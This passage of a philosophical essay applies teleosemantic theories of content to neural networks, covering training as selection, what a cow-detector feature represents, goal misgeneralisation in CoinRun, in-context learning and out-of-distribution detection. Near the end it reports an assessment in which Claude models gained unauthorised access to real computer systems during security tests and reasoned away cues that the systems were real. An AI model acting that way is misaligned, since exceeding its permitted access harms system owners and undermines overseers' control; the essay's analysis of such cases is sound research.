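- the evolutionary explanation of the system mentions that R carried this information;
- C is the condition that made the consumer's responses to R succeed.

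The second condition mentions correlation and not success, so Shea thought that it would break the circle.

Millikan replied that truth can explain success without natural information, which instead explains what simple representational systems rely on. In the frog's case, information explains how the eye produces true states often enough, while the truth of a particular state explains why the tongue met a fly. Her later work connects truth and information more closely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argued in 2017 that representations produced in the Normal way always carry natural information about their contents.

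Artiga thinks Shea's addition is too weak for Shea's purpose. Female *Photinus* fireflies flash to attract males, and a predatory species, *Photuris versicolor*, imitates the flash and eats the males that come. A male's brain state on seeing a flash raises the probability that a mate is present and also that a predator is, so it carries correlational information about both the condition for his success and a condition that would ruin it. More generally, false tokens of a state carry the same correlational information as true ones, so the information can't explain why the true ones led to success.

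Suppose a network has a feature that responds to green, and the network answers "cow" when the feature is active. Someone photographs a cow on a beach beside a green towel. The towel activates the feature, and the network gives the right answer. If we say that the network succeeded because it truly represented a cow, we leave out that the towel activated the feature and the cow didn't. This supports Shea's view that the input matters. But his condition doesn't exclude this lucky case, because the *type* of state may well correlate with cows. Millikan could exclude it by saying that the network did not succeed in the Normal way.

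Artiga also objects that a honeybee may perform a dance that no bee has performed before, pointing to a place where there is no nectar. This dance has never correlated with nectar there, so on Shea's condition it would have no content, yet it seems to have false content. A feature's exact state may also be unique, since an activation of exactly 3.71 may occur only once. Shea's revised 2018 definition covers whole ranges of states, which answers part of this objection.

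In Millikan's defence, Artiga points out that her theory defines content by past successes only. Biologists likewise call elephants' tusks an adaptation because selection favoured them in the past, even though ivory hunters have since made them a danger to the elephant. Calling a state a representation of food doesn't imply that it will lead to food this time, so the explanation isn't circular. Shea had anticipated this answer and thought that it made the explanation no more substantial. He is right that past successes explain a new one only if something has stayed the same, which here is the reason that sustained the correlation.

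The word "some" in Shea's second condition matters after a shift. If the domain can be the one that supplied the training data, the feature still meets the condition after engineers move the network, and it keeps its content. If the domain had to include the place where the network is now, a feature could lose its content there along with its information. It would then no longer be wrong about cows, because it would no longer represent them. The first reading is better because it allows for error where errors are most common.

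### Can training give a feature a function?

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) observes that a theory based solely on evolutionary history will have difficulty with language models, which never evolved. Most versions of teleosemantics don't rely on evolutionary history alone. David Papineau allows functions that come from learning, Dretske allowed those that come from conditioning, and Justin Garson argues that a process that retains some items and not others is enough to produce functions, even if nothing reproduces. In 2017 Millikan described proper functions as effects of devices "retained (not designed) despite selection pressures", in a passage that Bar-On quotes.

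*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) classifies gradient descent, the usual procedure for training a network, as cumulative selection on the network's parameters. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) compares the random starting weights to variation in a population, from which training amplifies helpful patterns. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) concludes that the function of a configuration of weights depends on its role in reducing error during training.

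Training differs from natural selection in two main ways. An ordinary training run has one network and no population of rivals, and the changes aren't random, because the program calculates which change would help before making it. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* treats the second difference as harmless, since breeders also control variation in the animals they select. The comparison is imperfect, because a breeder still raises many animals and keeps only some of them.

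The arithmetic of a single step gives a better reason to accept training as a source of functions. Let a be a feature's activation, v the weight that connects it to the output, p the network's probability for "cow", and y the label, which is 1 for a cow and 0 otherwise. With a standard measure of error and a step size η, the program makes the change

v → v − η(p − y)a.

Suppose a = 1, p = 0.6 and η = 0.1. If the picture has the label "cow", v rises by 0.04, and if not, v falls by 0.06. If the feature is inactive, v stays the same. So the feature's influence grows because it *was* active on pictures of cows. The program calculates the change in advance, but it uses what the feature did on an actual picture. Many engineers also shrink all the weights a little at every step, so a connection fades unless it keeps helping. This is close to what Garson calls differential retention.

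It may not matter whether we call this selection. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that on some prominent theories, including Shea's, learning is enough. Content depends on whether the feature persists because of its past contributions, and the formula shows that it does.

*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* accepts that teleosemantics can explain content in a system that already uses representations, but argues that the theory presupposes such a system and so can't explain how one first arises. At the start of training, a network's weights are random and no part of it has learned to use any other part. Teleosemantics doesn't identify the training step at which a feature begins to represent. This matters little if we only want to know what a feature represents after a million steps.

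On this view, the weights alone do not determine content. If a random number generator produced the exact weights of a trained network, the two networks would give the same answers, but only the trained one would have a history. Philosophers discuss a human version of this case, Swampman, who is a perfect copy of a person formed by chance. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Shea accepts that Swampman would not immediately have settled content.

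### Later layers as consumers

In a network, the later layers are the obvious consumers, and training fits them to the earlier ones in both directions. When the feature is active, the program changes each weight w that leads into it from an input x by

w → w − η(p − y)vx.

This formula contains v, the weight the output gives the feature, so how the producer changes depends on how the consumer uses the feature. If v is 0, the error on this output doesn't change the producer.

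Some readers of a feature don't meet this description. A researcher who fits a probe adjusts the probe but not the feature. The probe may extract plenty of information, but because it did not shape the feature, it doesn't give the feature content in Millikan's sense. Engineers sometimes freeze a network's early layers and train only a new last layer, as Grunenwald and colleagues did in their experiments on spurious correlations. The new layer learns to rely on features that were never adjusted to work with it. This is a borderline case, because Millikan requires a producer and a consumer designed to cooperate.

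### Accounts of language models

Philosophers who apply these ideas to language models differ over whether history matters. *Representation in large language models* describes Harding's (2023) three criteria for when a pattern of activations represents a property Z in a task. The pattern must carry information about Z, the system must use that information to perform the task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent Z. The paper drops the last criterion, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything alone. It also argues that tying the criteria to a task makes them less general.

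*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) similarly describes a feature as a correspondence between a model's internals and an external condition, which the model exploits in a task. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adopts Harding's criteria but questions whether activations that meet them are really *about* the world. It answers with a version of the "no miracles" argument, which philosophers of science use to infer from a theory's success that the things it describes are real.

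Coelho Mollo and Millière add a historical condition: a state represents something in the world if it carries information about that thing and training favoured the state for carrying that information. They distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting the next piece of text, from ultimate functions such as stating facts correctly. When human raters rank a model's answers partly by truthfulness, states that help it give true answers persist. A false answer is then a failure of function, and the model's states can keep their content even if it makes many such errors.

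They argue more cautiously that pre-training can have the same effect in limited domains. There are far more ways to describe a situation than situations, so a model that tracks the situation needs less capacity than one that memorises sentences. Their best example is Othello-GPT, a model trained only on records of moves in Othello games. Researchers found directions in its activations that encode whether each square is empty, holds a piece belonging to the player to move, or holds an opponent's piece. When the researchers changed a piece from "yours" to "mine" in the activations, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

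Others doubt that pre-training can do this. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) finds it hard to identify a function that involves the world in the task of predicting a missing word. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* grants that probable continuations of a text correlate with appropriate ones, but holds that only their probability causes the weights to change in pre-training. In fine-tuning, by contrast, raters reject inappropriate answers *because* they are inappropriate. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, argues only that language models may have a derivative, language-dependent form of reference. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière about which notion of grounding matters but considers the problem unsolved.

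This dispute is about which of two properties that coincide in training made the difference. It arises even for Othello-GPT. If a scorekeeper writes down a wrong but legal move, the model's internal board will match the written record rather than the real board. Coelho Mollo and Millière would count this as a misrepresentation of the board, while someone who thought the model's states concern only the record would count it as correct. Training on accurate records favours neither description, because in those records the written moves match the real ones.

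### What does a cow detector represent?

The same difficulty is easier to see in an image classifier. Suppose an engineer trains one on 5,000 pictures of cows in pasture, labelled "cow", and 5,000 pictures of streets and deserts, labelled "no cow". The single feature that drives the "cow" output might represent a cow, a pasture, or a cow in a pasture. We can test each candidate by checking whether it was present in all and only the pictures labelled "cow".

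| Training pictures | "Cow" | "Pasture" | "Cow in pasture" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cows in pasture; streets and deserts without cows | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The same, plus empty pastures labelled "no cow" | Fits | Fails | Fits |
| The same as the first, plus cows on beaches labelled "cow" | Fits | Fails | Fails |

The original training set doesn't rule out any of the three candidate contents. Adding a few photographs of empty pastures would rule out "pasture", but only photographs of cows elsewhere would rule out "cow in pasture".

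The choice of content matters after a shift. Suppose the feature responds to green ground, and a farmer uses the network in a wet spring when her herd is indoors. Of 1,000 pictures, 200 show empty green pasture, 100 show cows in barns and 700 show neither. The feature is active on the 200 pictures of pasture, none of which contains a cow, while 12.5% of the other 800 do. An active feature is now a sign that there is no cow. All 200 activations are false if the feature's content is "cow" or "cow in pasture", but true if it is "pasture".

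Harding's criteria don't decide whether the feature represents "cow" or "pasture" if the task consists of pictures like those in the original training set. A probe could decode either one from the feature, and silencing the feature would damage the network's answers whichever it represents. Misrepresentation is also possible with either content, for instance if a green lorry in a desert activated the feature.

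On Millikan's theory, a feature's content depends on what *explains* its past successes, not only on a count of cases. The answer "cow" reduced the error because the pictures were labelled "cow", and annotators gave them that label because they saw cows in them. An annotator would have labelled a picture of an empty pasture "no cow". This favours "cow" over "pasture" as the feature's content. It also favours "cow" over "cow in pasture", since we can explain the labels without mentioning grass. The cows' standing on grass then belongs to the Normal conditions, as part of how a feature sensitive to green did its job.

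Critics of Millikan will find this too generous. Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimu, which gain a mutation that makes them respond to red. They enjoy red things, so they climb a hill every morning to see the sunrise. Selection favours the mutation only because the climb keeps them away from predators in the valley. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan's theory implies that the kimu's state represents the absence of predators, while Pietroski thinks it obviously represents red. In the detector, green takes the place of red, and cows take the place of safety from predators. Karen Neander holds that a perceptual state represents what it has the function of responding to, which suggests "pasture" for the detector. The feature would then be correct about the farmer's fields, and the error would occur in the later layers, which infer a cow.

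"Cow in pasture" isn't easy to exclude either. Neander objected that Millikan's theory makes content too specific, because a frog's catch helps it only if the fly is free of infection and no crow is standing nearby. Millikan replied that the frog's eye isn't sensitive to anything that carries information about infections or crows, so its states can't represent their absence. This reply works for the frog, and it would exclude "cow in pasture" for a feature that responds only to green. But a feature could be sensitive to the combination, responding only when a cow's shape and grass are both present. Then only the explanation of the labels would count against "cow in pasture" as its content.

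That explanation relies on the annotators, and here a network differs from a frog. The frog's success depends on the fly itself, because light reflected from a fly doesn't feed it. The detector's success in training depends directly on the label. If annotators had labelled 200 plastic cows "cow", training would have strengthened the feature for being active on them. "Something an annotator would call a cow" therefore fits the training history at least as well as "cow". To prefer "cow", we have to extend the relevant history beyond the training program to the annotators and ask what they were responding to.

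*Making AI Intelligible* (2024), which considers teleosemantics as an account of AI systems, notes Jerry Fodor's complaint that functions leave content indeterminate. Bergman proposes accepting that some representations are indeterminate, much as some words are vague. This seems the most accurate description of a detector trained on the original training set. Error is still possible on this view, since an activation caused by a green lorry in the desert is false on all three readings. But there may be no fact about whether the 200 activations on the farmer's empty fields are errors.

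### The coin at the end of the level

The same question arises about a goal in a 2022 experiment by Langosco and colleagues. They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still went skilfully to the end instead of going for the coin. They called this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent had kept its abilities but used them for something other than the intended goal.

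In training, the agent always reached the coin and the end of the level together. The game's program gave the reward for the coin, just as the annotators gave the label for the cow, so the explanation of past rewards favours "coin" as the content of whatever state directs the agent. On that reading, the agent was trying to reach the coin and misrepresented where the coin was. If its goal was instead the end of the level, it succeeded.

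Coelho Mollo and Millière (2026) write that a good theory of content for networks should explain how error is possible and help predict what happens when we intervene. In this experiment the two requirements conflict. If the content is "coin", the agent made a mistake, but anyone who relied on that content would have predicted that the agent would follow the coin. The content "end of the level" leads to the correct prediction, but it implies that the agent made no mistake. One can keep both contents by distinguishing what training rewarded from what the agent learned to pursue, but then the history of rewards doesn't by itself determine the agent's goal.

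### What interventions could add

A researcher could replace the grass in a picture with sand and see whether the cow detector's feature stops activating. She could also activate the feature on a picture of a street and see whether the answer changes to "cow". In CoinRun, she could remove the coin from the screen. If the agent ran exactly as before, the sight of the coin would not be guiding it, and it would be harder to argue that the agent was pursuing the coin but had misjudged its position.

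Such experiments show what activates a feature and how later layers use it, and they are most informative when a feature has several uses. Suppose the detector also had an output for "farmland", and activating the feature raised both that output and the one for cows. The presence of pasture would explain the successes of both outputs, whereas the presence of cows would explain only those of the cow output. That would be a reason to say the feature represents pasture and one part of the network uses it as evidence of cows.

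*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) says that the parts of a network that carry content are not generally single neurons or even sets of neurons, and that the right intervention may replace a whole function. It also describes a hypothetical network that behaves like a simple circuit on every input except one. We could say that the network follows the simple circuit with one error, or that it perfectly follows a slightly more complicated circuit that includes the exception. The interventions are consistent with both descriptions, so calling the exception an error needs some other justification, which for Millikan would be the network's history.

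Engineers can also intervene on a network's training history, which biologists can rarely do with an organism's history. They could retrain the network from the same random starting weights with the grass blurred in every picture. If the feature no longer formed, its formation must have depended on the correlation between grass and the label. If it formed anyway, the cows' shapes were probably enough to produce it. This would show which correlation the training used, but not whether the feature's content is determined by that correlation or by the purpose that the labels served.

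### When further training changes content

Further training adds to a feature's history, so it can change the feature's content even on Millikan's view. It can change what the feature responds to, how the network uses the feature, or both. For example, the detector's feature might respond to green ground at first and to something else after further training.

| Change in further training | Content if use decides | Content if response decides |
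|---|---|---|
| The feature comes to respond to cows' shapes, and still drives the "cow" output | "Cow" before and after | Changes from "pasture" to "cow" |
| The feature still responds to green ground, but now drives an output that maps pasture | Changes from "cow" to "pasture" | "Pasture" before and after |

Millikan's emphasis on consumers favours the middle column, and Neander's theory favours the right-hand one. In the first case, a follower of Millikan would say that the engineer had made the representation more accurate without changing what it represents.

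A single use can't establish a function. If an engineer connects the old feature to a new output by hand, the feature has no history of helping that output. Coelho Mollo and Millière draw the same distinction between two robot systems. In SayCan, a language model breaks instructions into steps for a robot, but the success or failure of the robot's actions never changes the model. They conclude that the robot's body gives the model no new content. RT-2's makers, however, trained the model further on the robot's actions, so states that help it act successfully can acquire new functions.

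How much further training is enough? Biologists face a similar question about parts whose use has changed. Penguins' flippers and emus' shrunken wings descend from wings used for flight but no longer have that function. To account for this, Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed that functions depend on *recent* selection. In the ranger's classifier, further training left the snow feature with little effect on the answer. If only recent history counts, the feature has nearly lost its old function of helping to identify quail. But the loss doesn't happen at any particular step, and Bergman's comparison with vague words seems apt for the steps in between.

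A frozen network has no recent selection. Peter Schwartz suggested that when a trait no longer varies, it keeps its function only if it is still useful. This rule would remove a frozen cow detector's function soon after a harmful shift, so the detector could no longer be wrong about cows. It is more sensible to count the last period of training as the recent history, however long ago it ended.

Language models complicate this, because they can learn a task from examples in a prompt while their weights stay the same. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that such examples may temporarily establish new functions. Since the model retains nothing after the conversation, this doesn't look like selection by past effects. But on Millikan's theory, new items can also derive functions from the mechanism that produces them. If a chameleon's skin turns a shade that no chameleon has shown before, that shade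 still has the function of matching the leaf behind it, because the mechanism that produced it has the function of matching backgrounds. Likewise, if training has given a model a mechanism for adapting to its prompt, the states it produces could have new content for the length of one conversation. When Lampinen and colleagues told a model that it was "opposite day", the content of the direction that had separated true from false answers may have changed in this way, or the direction may have represented the expected answer all along.

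## Can a network tell which domain it is in?

Local information helps only a user that stays inside the domain or can *track* it, which means telling where it ends. According to *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery*, Millikan held in 2004 that locally recurrent signs give knowledge to animals that can learn to track the domains in which the signs are reliable. A fox that never leaves North Wood does not need to track the domain, because its habits keep it among the footprints it learned from.

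Engineers choose the examples a network learns from, and other people later choose its inputs. Nothing connects these two choices in the way that a fox's territory connects its next track to its earlier ones. A deployed network therefore depends on the last of Millikan's four conditions of use, the ability to read other signs that mark the domain's boundary. The network may respond to such signs itself, or engineers may add a separate test that flags unfamiliar inputs.

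### Cues in the input

People track domains whenever they read. The word "clear" has several uses, each copied from earlier uses of the same kind, and a reader needs the context to know which one is meant. In the abstract of *Tracking the Domains of Conventional Signs*, Millikan wrote that reading a conventional sign is mainly a matter of tracking its natural domain. She thought hearers can do this much as a fox does, without representing the speaker's intentions. *Is verbal understanding an extended form of perception?* gives reason to doubt this. A speaker in Paris who says "It is raining" on the phone may mean that it is raining in Chicago, and the hearer has to work out which city she has in mind.

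A language model has a similar problem, since "It is raining" is a sign of rain in a weather bulletin but not in a novel. Earlier sentences often settle which kind of text it is. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, argued that models learn to infer this because it helps them predict the next word. In their theory, every training document has a hidden "concept", such as the pattern of a short biography, which goes from a name to a nationality to an occupation. The model's prediction is an average over concepts, weighted by how probable the text so far makes each one:

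P(next words | text) = Σ P(next words | concept, text) × P(concept | text), where the sum runs over the concepts.

Suppose that one text in ten is a bulletin and the rest are novels, and that each of a text's first four sentences is three times as probable in a bulletin as in a novel. Those four sentences raise the odds that the text is a bulletin from 1:9 to 81:9, so the probability rises from 10% to 90%. Suppose also that rain reports are equally common in both kinds of text, and that 90% of those in bulletins and none of those in novels are true. The probability that the next rain report is true then rises from 9% to 81%.

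Xie and colleagues used the theory to explain in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in a prompt. For example, one prompt gives the nationalities of Albert Einstein and Mahatma Gandhi and ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, an early large language model, gave "Polish" the highest probability. Few training documents look like this prompt, because a biography moves from nationality to occupation rather than to another person.

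They proved that the predictions still become as good as possible with enough examples, if two conditions hold. The concept behind the prompt must be one of those that produced the training documents, and each example must favor that concept over every rival by more than the awkward joins between examples can offset. The weight of each rival then shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. The proof assumes that the model has learned the training distribution exactly and that documents come from a simple kind of random process. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) therefore warns that the result is not a theorem about arbitrary prompts in natural language.

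Later measurements fit the theory well. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 examples of how a certain character would answer yes-or-no questions. One character believed that life has no meaning. The model's own answers shifted towards the character's slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelled off. Bayes' theorem produces such an S-shaped curve, because

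log odds after the examples = log odds before + evidence from the examples.

Later examples added less evidence than early ones. Steering the model's activations acted like a change in the prior odds, meaning the odds before any examples. A formula built on these assumptions predicted the model's answer probabilities in held-out settings with an average correlation of 0.98. This fit shows that the model's answers depend on the context much as the theory requires, though it doesn't prove that the model computes these odds internally.

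### When the source is new or changes

Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on artificial sources because the ideal prediction can be calculated for them but not for ordinary text. In one experiment, each sequence of symbols came from one of three families of sources, and the input did not include a label for the family. After four symbols, the larger networks' predictions were only 0.0052 and 0.0025 bits worse than the ideal in two training runs.

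A network can also use what it infers about a source to interpret a symbol that is new in that source. In one family, some symbols were more common than others whatever came before them. When a symbol appeared for the first time, networks trained on this family used the rest of the sequence to predict what would follow. Networks trained on a family without such shared preferences made almost uniform predictions. This is correct because the rest of the sequence doesn't help predict what follows a new symbol in that family.

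Feder and Urbanke then tested networks on sources that didn't follow the rules of the training sources. In one family, each of 64 symbols stood for a pair of values that changed independently. They shuffled the labels, so that a symbol no longer stood for its usual pair. After 1,024 symbols, the network still lost 2.309 bits per symbol more than a predictor given the source. An ideal Bayesian predictor given only the training family did about as badly, at 2.299 bits. A predictor can't find the right source from more context if that source is not among its candidates, which is why Xie and colleagues needed their first condition.

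In another test, a source of the usual kind changed its rules after 256 symbols. At the 1,024th symbol, the network's predictions were still 0.350 bits worse than they would have been without the change. All its training sequences had come from unchanging sources, so it treated the old evidence as still relevant. Similarly, if the bulletin turns into a novel after 20 sentences, and each new sentence is three times as probable in a novel as in a bulletin, a reader who assumes a single source needs 18 new sentences to reach even odds between the two.

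Feder and Urbanke predict that language models will have the same two weaknesses, although their own networks had at most 26 million parameters. The second weakness may be milder in practice, because real training documents sometimes change source partway through, as when a novel quotes a bulletin.

Image networks can use context too. Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023), in *Context is Environment*, gave networks unlabelled examples from the test environment and reported significantly better performance on new environments. Invariant risk minimisation, by contrast, tries to discard correlations that vary between environments. A network that can recognise its environment can keep such a correlation and use it only where it holds.

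The ranger's pictures show how unlabelled examples could help. In the first year, 10% of the snowy pictures showed hare tracks, and in the second year 50% did. Suppose a network receives eight snowy pictures with clear toes, and four of the tracks are plainly a hare's. That mix is about 60 times as probable in the second year as in the first. If the two years were equally likely beforehand, the pictures are now about 98% likely to come from the second. The network could then ignore snow when it classifies a ninth picture in which the toes are too blurred to read.

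Boundary cues are themselves local signs. A fox can recognize North Wood by the smell of pines only until someone plants pines across the river, and the style of a bulletin is a sign that it is real only where few people imitate that style. A further cue might reveal the imitation, but that cue also has a domain. Tracking therefore makes a user less dependent on staying in the right place, but some dependence remains because the user eventually relies on a sign whose boundary it can't detect.

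A network may also discount the cues it receives, or recognise a boundary without changing its behaviour. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. Anthropic later took the outputs that one model, Claude Mythos 5, had seen during its incident and showed each one in isolation to a separate copy of the model. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be probably from real systems. During the incident, the model's written reasoning had clearly reached that conclusion at only about 1% of its steps. Anthropic attributes the difference to biased reasoning. The comparison with domains is not Anthropic's, but in those terms the model could read the boundary cues one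 at a time, while the context led it to explain them away. Stronger hints that the systems were real made the model more likely to write that they might be, but did not significantly change what it did. Only an unambiguous statement stopped it from pursuing its original route.

### A separate test for unfamiliar inputs

Engineers can also check each input before anyone relies on the network's answer. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. For the ranger's classifier, it could work as follows:

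1. Choose a score that should be higher for unfamiliar pictures. One option is 1 minus the probability the network gives its preferred answer. Another is the distance between the picture's activations and those of the most similar training pictures.
2. Compute the score for 1,000 ordinary pictures held back from training.
3. Set a threshold that 950 of these pictures fall below.
4. Compute the score for each new picture, and flag the picture if it is above the threshold.

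To evaluate such a test, researchers must decide which pictures count as unfamiliar. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) suggests using pictures from a class left out of training or from another collection. Researchers usually report two numbers. The ranking score, also used for the pneumonia networks, is here the probability that a random unfamiliar picture scores higher than a random familiar one. The miss rate is the share of unfamiliar pictures that score below the threshold.

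Generative models can estimate how probable a picture is, but they can give a high likelihood to a picture that is quite unlike their training data. In 2019 Nalisnick and colleagues found that models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to those photographs. A biased coin shows how this can happen. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, which is about 3.5 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 90 heads and 10 tails. Yet 100 heads would come up only about once in 38,000 attempts, because there are so many sequences with roughly 90 heads.

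Three years later, Fang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can learn the task in general. The training data contain only familiar inputs, and some source of unfamiliar inputs might fall within any region a test learns to accept. They also identified conditions under which learning is possible, so their result doesn't rule out success on a restricted problem.

Recent tests do very well on some restricted problems. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) compares pictures with words for things outside the familiar classes. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) compares many scores on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of 1,000 kinds of object. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) introduces 655 unfamiliar pictures from ImageNet's validation set and tries 21 detectors on them. The table gives some of each paper's best results.

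| Familiar pictures | Unfamiliar pictures | Ranking score | Miss rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | Handwritten digits | 1.000 | 0% | *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 (a hundred other classes) | 0.918 | 37% | *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* |
| ImageNet | iNaturalist (wildlife photographs) | 0.993 | 3% | *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* |
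| ImageNet | ImageNet-O (other objects) | 0.958 | 18% | *Fi-ImageNet-1k* |
| ImageNet | NINCO (other objects, checked by hand) | 0.902 | 44% | *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* |
| ImageNet | Pictures from ImageNet's own validation set | 0.842 | 65% | *Fi-ImageNet-1k* |

Digits are easy to tell from animals, but unfamiliar pictures are harder to tell from familiar ones the more they resemble them. Part of the progress comes from better networks. Using the simplest score, which is based on the network's preferred answer, *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports a ranking score of 0.884 on iNaturalist for ResNet-50, an older network. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* reports 0.940 using the same method with a newer network.

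Some of the high scores may reflect how people collected the pictures. If every unfamiliar picture comes from another collection, a test can succeed by responding to that collection's typical framing or image quality, much as a network could recognise a hospital from its X-rays. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* traces one apparent improvement in detection to this kind of clue. The best detector misses 65% of pictures from ImageNet's own validation set, which may be partly because they offer fewer of these clues, though they may also be harder.

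A miss rate is also a poor guide to how often a flag is right. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pictures are unfamiliar and the test misses 65 of them. It flags the other 35, along with 5% of the 9,900 familiar pictures, which is 495. Someone then has to look through 530 flagged pictures, of which only about 7% are unfamiliar.

Many of these tests rely on the network's own activations or answers, so they can miss what the network misses. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examines marks and other artefacts in 11,355 images from three public datasets, including one of skin lesions. Among artefacts that were hard to detect, tests usually did better on those that resembled the region the network relied on, for example in colour. The researchers also swapped the artefacts' colours to rule out other differences between the images as the cause.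 A test may therefore miss an obvious change because the network has learned to ignore that part of the picture.

### Familiar pictures outside the domain

Even a perfect test for unfamiliar inputs would not track a domain in Millikan's sense. Unit 30 in the ranger's network responds to three-toed prints, which are a sign of quail only where no other animal leaves them. The test would show whether a picture looks familiar, but not whether quail are the only animals that leave such prints where it was taken.

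| | Only quail leave such prints here | Other birds leave them too |
|---|---|---|
| Picture looks familiar | A quail track in the ranger's forest | A pheasant track on similar ground in the bird reserve |
| Picture looks unfamiliar | A quail track in red clay, lit by a torch | A pheasant track on a beach |

A test would flag the quail track in red clay, although the toes are as good a sign of quail there as anywhere. It would also accept the pheasant track in the reserve, where the toes no longer distinguish quail from other birds. Better scores can't fix this, because a score depends only on the picture x. If P(x) is the same in two places, the scores have the same distribution in both, and the ranking score is exactly 0.5 for every possible test, even if P(quail | x) has changed completely.

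Engineers could look at many pictures together instead of judging each one alone. They might, for instance, record how often unit 30 fires. Here are the rates for the ranger's four sets of pictures, beside the share of firings that are correct:

| Pictures | Share on which the unit fires | Quail, if the unit fires |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 47.5% | 95% |
| Hikers' pictures | 5.9% | 15% |
| Bird reserve | 90% | 50% |
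| Pheasant forest | 48.4% | 1.9% |

The record would show a change in the hikers' pictures and in the reserve. It would show almost no change in the pheasant forest, where the unit is most misleading, because pheasants have replaced quail there in nearly the same numbers.

A test that used the whole picture might detect that the soil or plants in the pheasant forest were new. But it would give the same result for new soil in a forest without pheasants, where the network's answers would still be good. To tell these cases apart, a network needs a cue connected with the reason for the correlation, which here is the absence of other birds with similar feet. A photograph's location would be such a cue for a system that had also learned where pheasants live.
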